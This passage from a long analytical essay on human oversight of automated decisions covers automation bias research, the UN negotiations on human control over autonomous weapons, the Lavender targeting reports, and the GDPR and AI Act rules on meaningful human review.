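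In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, people saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. Such an employee may go along with a discriminatory program if the company seems content with it. Doctors may face similar pressure from the law. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. People will probably agree with a machine more often if they expect trouble for disagreeing, but 13 interviews and a legal analysis don't show how much more often.

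### Endoscopists without their software

A supervisor needs enough skill to recognise bad work, and may lose that skill if a machine does the work for long enough. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to Sánchez, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these in the three months before the centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% in the three months after, when they were using the software on other patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study only compares two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of it.

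A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' results changed little, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

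Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so doctors may regain lost skill after they stop using the software. This would be only partly reassuring, because a hospital whose software suddenly fails is in the Polish situation. The studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because the plausible ranges of their estimates overlap. The Polish study estimates that exposure to the software multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69 (range 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors finding a polyp is 0.93 (range 0.76 to 1.12).

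The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. Its doctors were gaining experience during the trial, and three of the seven inexperienced ones carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Another study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a "reassuring signal". But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

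### When review adds errors

A reviewer who both misses mistakes and rejects correct outputs can make the results worse. Suppose a program grants or refuses parking permits, and an employee reviews every decision. Let e be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

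e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Here e(1 − d) stands for the program's mistakes that the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f for the mistakes that the reviewer adds. Suppose there are 1,000 applications, with the invented values e = 0.05, d = 0.4 and f = 0.03. The program makes 50 mistakes, of which the reviewer catches 20 and misses 30. The reviewer overturns only 3% of the 950 correct decisions, but this adds 28.5 mistakes, so review increases the total from 50 to 58.5. The catch rate of 0.4 is near the top of the range in the mammogram experiment, where readers correctly rated between 20% and 46% of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

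Review reduces the number of mistakes only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. In the example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the wrong decisions, or overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct ones. The same reviewer can help with a bad program and do harm with a good one:

| Program's error rate | Mistakes in 1,000 before review | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 |
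| 5% | 50 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 35.7 |

If Dell'Acqua is right that people put in less effort when the program is better, d would also fall as we go down the table, and the last figure would be too optimistic.

Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have rejected good answers or asked it poor questions.

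The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary second examination, so it may be worth accepting many wrong overrides to catch one more cancer. An organisation can also have people review only the doubtful cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications look doubtful and contain 40 of the 50 mistakes. Reviewing only those 200 leaves 24 of the 40 mistakes and adds 4.8 new ones. With the 10 mistakes in the unreviewed applications, the total is 38.8. This works only if the program can identify the doubtful cases and people can judge them reasonably well, and cases that are hard for a program may also be hard for people.

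### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found people over-rely on a machine less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. A caseworker, for example, could read the file and write down a judgment before the fraud score appears, which gives the office a second opinion independent of the score. This extra step takes up much of the time the program was supposed to save, so an office may want to reserve it for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

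Explanations of a machine's output can increase over-reliance, because people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the output is right. They reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A caseworker can check "This payslip gives a different employer from the application" in a minute, but probably can't check a list of twenty weighted factors that quickly.

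People may avoid being misled by a machine's assistance only because they ignore it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct. They relied too much on an AI model when shown its full output. Showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to prevent this, but it also did not help them when the model was right. The researchers suspect that the raters may have ignored the contrasting outputs.

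Better controls helped in the driving simulator, where shared steering led to faster reactions. Training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice in a trial that Sánchez describes. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who then received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

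An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how it worked. The article also gives examples of successful supervision, including child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. Such experts often have information about a family that the algorithm lacks, which may help them catch its errors.

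### Remedies that still need testing

None of the experiments described here tested the obvious recommendation of giving people more time, so they do not show whether a caseworker needs 90 minutes for each claim or would do as well with 30.

Giving reviewers the authority to refuse can raise f as well as d. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could reject any recommendation, and they partly used this freedom to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend clear guidelines on when to override, which their participants also asked for, and regular monitoring of decisions for bias. An organisation could also protect reviewers from penalties for disagreeing in good faith, and ask them for reasons whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing is not always less work.

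The participants also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Feedback is often hard to give because the outcome can't be observed. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but to learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, it would have to lend to a few people it would normally reject. Inserting cases with known answers, as the welfare office planned to do, is cheaper.

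Some mistakes show up only when someone counts them across many cases. Before anyone had evaluated it independently, hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors and nurses who received the alerts saw one patient at a time, so more training or time at the bedside would not have shown them these error rates.

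## Human control over weapons that select their own targets

A doctor who receives a false sepsis alert can at least examine the patient, but a commander who launches a weapon that selects its own targets may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon acts on sensor data and a stored description of its targets. The commander can choose the description and the area, but not who will drive past three hours later and match the description.

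Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the drafting. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, accepts that people must keep some control. States disagree about how much control people should have, when they should exercise it, and whether a treaty should require it.

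### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three duties under the law of war, or international humanitarian law, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and a related rule protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn it would break the other rules.

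All three duties depend on facts that can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move its soldiers and then returns. The bus is a lawful target while the army is using it. An hour later it may be carrying civilians and no longer be a lawful target, though its shape and engine heat are the same. Attacking a tank carries less of this risk because a tank is a military objective "by nature", however it is being used.

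A strike on a tank can still be wrong because of where the tank is. Suppose an army sends a munition to search a district for armoured vehicles, and there are twenty places where it might find one. Eighteen have no civilians nearby. At the other two, the vehicle would be next to a block of flats, and a strike would kill thirty civilians. The average over the twenty places is three civilian deaths, which the commander might consider proportionate. But each possible strike would kill either no civilians or thirty, so by relying on the average, the commander would also have accepted two strikes that would be much harder to justify.

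The commander could exclude those two places from the search, or have somebody look at a picture before each strike. A shorter search would also help, since the commander's information about the district gets less reliable with every hour. Artillery crews have always accepted some of this uncertainty, but a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas the Harpy munition can circle for nine hours.

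### Dignity, compliance and accountability

Supporters of new rules make three main arguments. One is that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. On this view, if someone dies in an attack, another person should at least have made a decision about them, rather than a machine just matching them to a stored profile.

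The dignity argument is hard to accept as a complete case against autonomous weapons. An artillery crew firing over a hill also gives little thought to the individual soldiers it kills, and civilians might prefer an accurate machine to a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. The argument also has little force against a weapon that attacks empty radar stations. But better sensors would not answer it, because it does not depend on the present state of technology.

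The argument from legal compliance does depend on what the technology can do. According to Anews, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. A sensor might well detect a rifle, but it also has to detect whether the man holding it is trying to surrender. The ICRC adds two concerns that would remain even if sensors improved. Police might use these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

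The accountability argument is the one Sparrow made about surrendering soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns of an "erosion of accountability" for violations of the law. In its drafts, the GGE answered that states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is sound as a legal rule, but it doesn't help a commander foresee what the weapon will do. The rule is fair only if commanders also have the means to control the weapon.

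### Why some states think existing law is enough

Russia took the opposing view at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said autonomy had "big advantages" under humanitarian law. He also said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide its form.

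The United States had explained some possible advantages in a 2018 working paper. Munitions that deactivate themselves leave fewer explosives for children to find, and automatic guidance can bring a missile closer to its intended target. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot can also hold its fire longer than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself.

These benefits are real or at least plausible, but most do not require a weapon to choose its own target. A missile, for example, can steer itself accurately towards a vehicle that a person has picked. Arkin's argument, however, concerns the decision to fire, and supporting it would require evidence that such machines harm fewer civilians in actual fighting. That evidence is hard to obtain because, as Anews notes, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

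Both sides agree that existing law applies, so the claim that it suffices is partly true. Austria replied at the September meeting that states need legal clarity, and that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. For example, a commander cannot work out from the duty to take feasible precautions whether three hours is too long to let a munition search. One army might allow ten minutes and another nine hours, and both could say they were obeying the law.

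### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with a status date of 18 December, recorded wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters in advance. The draft would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, including any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other LAWS would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through listed measures.

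The list begins with a responsible chain of command, in which a human must assess the legal obligations. This requirement rules out leaving the assessment to software, but it doesn't specify whether a human must assess each strike or only the mission as a whole.

States should also make sure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. States can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. In the hypothetical search for armoured vehicles, the commander might restrict the munition to a stretch of road without houses and limit it to fifteen minutes and one strike. The commander would still not choose the vehicle, but would know roughly how bad the result could be. These limits are the strongest of the measures because they work even if the radio link fails.

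The draft also says the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and it expressly includes changes made through real-time machine learning. The munition could not, for example, learn during its flight that delivery vans often travel ahead of the armoured vehicles and add vans to its targets on its own. For weapons, this deals with much of Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning in use, although the army would still have to understand what the system had learned before launch.

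Finally, it should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism that makes it destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that blows itself up after an hour would satisfy the clause even if nobody could deactivate it sooner. The timer would limit how long the munition is dangerous, but it couldn't respond to new information, such as a school bus coming into view.

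The draft also asked states to keep LAWS within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects.

### What changed in the final report

The GGE finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is on the meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had explained some of his own changes on 3 September. His explanation is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

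The table sets the clauses of the December draft beside what the participants and observers reported about the later text.

| December 2025 draft | Later text, as reported |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal duties and due regard for ethics | Human Rights Watch reports that the reference to ethics is gone. |
| Effects that people can anticipate and control, through limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Human Rights Watch reports no cut here. |
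| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Turkey's delegate read the matching clause as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised. |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Human Rights Watch reports no cut here. |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The ICRC reports that the limit on targets had already gone by July. |
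| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | The Chair removed this paragraph by 3 September. |
| Attention to the rules in design and development as well as use | Human Rights Watch reports that the references to design and development are gone. |
| Measures to ensure that people understand a weapon's abilities, limits and effects | The Chair changed this to ensuring that they can be understood. |

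Human Rights Watch's account is accurate on ethics, design and development, all of which the December draft mentions. The group also says that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words were in the July 2026 draft, in a paragraph the ICRC praised, but not in the December draft. On this point, the final report is therefore weaker than the July draft but no weaker than the December draft.

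Human Rights Watch also says that the scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch described the result slightly differently, as requiring control to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase is narrower than all international law but arguably wider than humanitarian law, because many lawyers think human rights law continues to apply in war. The difference would matter to a prosecutor relying on human rights law.

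The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed because of a disagreement over whether to use "shall" or "should". Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He left the matter to possible future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil regretted. Without this paragraph and the references to design, the text covers less of the period before a weapon reaches the commander, when engineers decide whether anyone will be able to stop it.

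In den Bosch's reason for changing "are understood" to "can be understood" was that nobody can guarantee understanding, which is true. But the new wording, like the tracing condition, requires only that people be in a position to understand, so an army could satisfy it by providing an excellent manual, even if no commander read it.

### Meaningful, context-appropriate or appropriate

Article 36 had asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, with adequate information about the target area. The GGE's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", replaces that threshold with one that varies. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the Chair's own questions about the phrase, including whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target, and which features of the context should determine how much control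 is needed and when. The questions are sensible, but the phrase was supposed to answer them. The title of a side event at the group's last session included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

According to the United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting in September 2026 that it preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state could argue from the word order that only the judgment has to be human and that software can exercise the control.

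The United States uses a third phrase. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current in spring 2026. A senior official can waive the special review of a new autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. A defence law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any such waiver.

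A 2018 US government paper explained that no single level of human judgment suits every context. The directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law, but it does not require them to control the weapon manually. A munition that searches for armoured vehicles could meet this standard even if nobody can contact it after launch. Article 36's standard would also require the commander to have adequate information about each attack, so the search would have to be short and narrow.

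The directive is stricter than the word "appropriate" suggests. Testing must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it stops or prompts the operator for input if it can't. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department has to test it again. These rules resemble the December draft's limits on time, area and changes to the mission. The United States therefore can't oppose a treaty only on the grounds that such limits are unworkable. A treaty would, however, stop the United States from changing the rules by itself.

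### Turkey's reading of the same words

On 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said that Turkey was ready to join the consensus, provided that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that these references should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey took the word "must" in the report to describe duties that a state already had. Turkey is not a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out many of the rules on attacks, so it may have fewer such duties than its neighbours.

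Austria joined the same consensus, and a week later its delegate said that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". If a munition searches for three hours without a radio link, Turkey could say that the commander controlled it by setting its limits before launch. It is harder to see how Austria could say that a human always remained in control. The situation resembles that of Crootof's imagined states X and Z, which endorse the same phrase but require very different things of their armies.

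Part of Turkey's statement is uncontroversial, since hardly anyone demands constant direct control at every phase. But Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, and most of the states that accepted the report wanted it to be one. Austria and Turkey can leave this disagreement unresolved while the text is not legally binding, but a treaty that changes what armies do would require a decision on whether programming a weapon before launch is enough human control.

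The Chair did settle one such question about the definition, recording that a system counts as a LAWS because of what it can do, not what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a category of objects from which the system chooses. If a commander identifies five tanks on a hill and sends a missile that hits any of them, the weapon seems to fall outside the definition, whereas a weapon that attacks whatever tank it finds falls inside it. American policy similarly classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they attack only "specific target groups" chosen by an operator.

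### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November without opening them, but it gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form.

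Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the president of the conference told reporters. The Cyprus Mail reports that Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

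The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both have a point. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, only told the experts to consider proposals and possible measures over ten days in 2022. The new mandate at least specifies that the outcome should be an instrument. But the parties decide by consensus, so one state can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding in 2028.

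China and the United Kingdom wanted the work to stay within the CCW and proceed by consensus. Supporters of a treaty could instead go to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a vote, or negotiate on their own, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines. They would probably get stronger rules that way, but the states most likely to build these weapons could refuse to join.

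Before the conference, the ICRC had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but asked for two additions. The first would prohibit any LAWS triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This would outlaw Sparrow's aircraft without anyone having to prove that it could not recognise a surrender. The second would limit all other LAWS to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. A weapon could then never lawfully select a bus, even one carrying soldiers. The armoured vehicle next to the block of flats would still be a permissible type of target, so the limits on time and area would remain necessary.

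### What the counts of supporters measure

News reports and campaigners give several numbers for the states that support new rules, and the numbers measure different things:

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 40 in 2021 | New international law on autonomous weapons, although China wanted it to cover only their use |
| 42 in September 2025 | Moving towards negotiations on the basis of the Chair's text |
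| 76 in September 2026, of which 70 were CCW parties | Moving to negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
| 163 in October 2026 | A resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument |
| More than 95 in November 2026 | A treaty, in statements during the Review Conference |

The first figure comes from Human Rights Watch. The 2025 figure comes from the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025), and Anews attributes the last figure to Stop Killer Robots too.

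The General Assembly vote produced the largest number, but it was also the easiest to reach, because all UN members can vote there, whether or not they belong to the CCW, and the resolution binds none of them. The resolution also calls for "an instrument", which could mean a political declaration as well as a treaty. The 70 parties are a better measure of support within the CCW, where they make up about 55% of the 128 members. Under a majority rule, they could have opened negotiations in September. Under consensus, a single state's objection would have been enough to block them.

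The remaining states were also not necessarily opponents. Some may have said nothing, and others, like the United Kingdom, stressed the need for broad support without opposing a treaty at that meeting. The rise from 42 to 76 in a year is still substantial, because both figures are for states willing to start negotiations within the same process.

### Twenty seconds for a name

All these drafts concern weapons that attack without a person's approval. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system whose targets people still had to approve. Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and that the main check was whether the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about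 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to verify every target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records.

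If the officers are right, the approval was hardly control at all. The approving officer would have been much like the person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on, except that the officer knew the system was often wrong. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 names in an hour. Checking the target's sex finds a mistake only when the system has marked a woman, so it would miss nearly all the wrongly marked men. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been mistakes.

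Meaningful control depends on whether the person approving a target has independent information, enough skill to judge it, and permission to say no. Automation bias makes these conditions more important. A short approval time is not decisive by itself. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot may also have only seconds, and an analyst who had studied a man's file for a week could approve his name in 20 seconds.

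The analysts' logs would differ between the two accounts. If analysts really verified each target, the logs should contain sources other than Lavender and a fair number of rejected names, with reasons. If they only checked that each target was a man, there would be few rejections and hardly any reasons. The army could also test its analysts as the welfare office tested its caseworkers, by inserting invented files of people who are plainly civilians and counting how many they approve. A training exercise would allow this test without risk to anyone.

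The GGE's text would probably not cover Lavender under either account. Its definition covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whereas with Lavender a person approved the name and aircrews carried out the attack. The December draft called for states to reduce automation bias as much as possible, but only in LAWS, although the bias is most dangerous where a person has to approve a machine's suggestions. If a single click counts as human intervention, a state could also evade the rules by adding a button to a weapon. The duty of precaution would still apply, so a court could ask whether the attackers could feasibly have done more than a 20-second check to verify the target.

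## Human oversight and liability in civilian law

Human control can be a formality in civilian systems as well as in weapons. If the law forbids a computer to refuse loans by itself, for example, a bank can have an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends it. Two European laws try to prevent this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that machines take alone. The AI Act of 2024 sets out what people must be able to do when they oversee certain systems. Whether anyone must compensate a person harmed by a system is largely a separate question, governed by liability law.

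### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

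Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a decision can fall within it even when an employee is involved. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention". In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that this oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only a score and a button would not meet this standard.

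A reviewer could also have every power and document the guidelines require and still never disagree with the program. That alone doesn't make the review nominal, because if the program is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer should agree with it that often. The bank could plant errors, as the welfare office planned to, to find out whether the officer is really deciding.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since added the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to its own version. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. The reform gives more detail on what human involvement means but requires it in fewer cases. It permits most significant automated decisions if certain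 safeguards are in place, and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### How a credit score became a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

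If the law had accepted this division of labour, nobody would have owed OQ a useful explanation. The lender had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had officially made no decision. The hospital director whose supplier kept its methods confidential was in much the same position as the lender.

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the case gave the Court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court held that the article applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when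 the score is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if no individual complains. It held that a national law authorising automated decisions must safeguard the rights to human intervention and to challenge the result. Article 22 itself spells out those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

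The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. If the caseworkers in the welfare office suspended nearly every claim that the program flagged, the fraud score could count as the decision, even though a caseworker signed each letter. If they dismissed most of the flags after reading the file, the score probably would not count as the decision. Even if it did, the office might be allowed to use the program under a national law with safeguards, since the regulation mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could authorise.

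The Court did not say how strongly people must rely on a score. Strong reliance is easy to establish when a bank follows the score in "almost all cases". A bank that followed it in 80% of cases could more easily argue that its reliance was not strong enough, and it might also be using the score sensibly.

Article 22 still had its original wording in spring 2026, although the European Commission had proposed to change it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Commission published a package of changes to data law and the AI Act in November 2025, and lawmakers then dealt with the AI Act separately because its deadlines were close. The proposed Article 22 would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision instead. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.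 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text under discussion among the member states appeared to drop the change. If lawmakers revive it, companies will have a new argument against the Court's reading, which relied partly on the article's present structure.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many programs that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide on public benefits, as well as safety components of products such as lifts. The learning software in Matthias's lifts would probably not qualify, because a 2026 amendment excludes systems that serve only efficiency or convenience and whose failure would not endanger anyone. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the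 organisation that uses it.

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must enable the overseers to do five things "as appropriate and proportionate".

First, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. In the welfare office, a caseworker would need to know which kinds of claim the program handles badly. Second, they must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Third, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, so that nobody mistakes a fraud score for a probability. Fourth, they must be able to decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

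Finally, the overseers must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The safe state depends on the system. A delivery robot can usually stand still safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot. If the welfare office stops its fraud program, the payments should presumably continue so that families are not left without an income.

The duty concerning automation bias is the least convincing of the five, since people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it, as the physicians with AI training did. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but it is much harder to check whether a caseworker keeps it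 in mind while working, and the provider has no influence over the caseworker's workload.

The deployer does have that influence. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If "support" includes enough time, which seems a reasonable reading, the welfare office would breach this duty by tripling the number of flags without hiring anyone. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart may show who has authority, but it isn't evidence that they can use it well.

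Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer missed 30% of false matches, one reviewer would let through 300 out of 1,000, while two who made their mistakes independently would let through 90. But two people comparing the same similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement if it considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where somebody may lose their freedom because of a false match.

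### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied in 2026. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and set these dates:

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
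| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair reason to delay a requirement that a company must build into its product, but a weaker one for delaying Article 26, since an employer needs no technical standard to train a reviewer and give them the authority to overrule the system.

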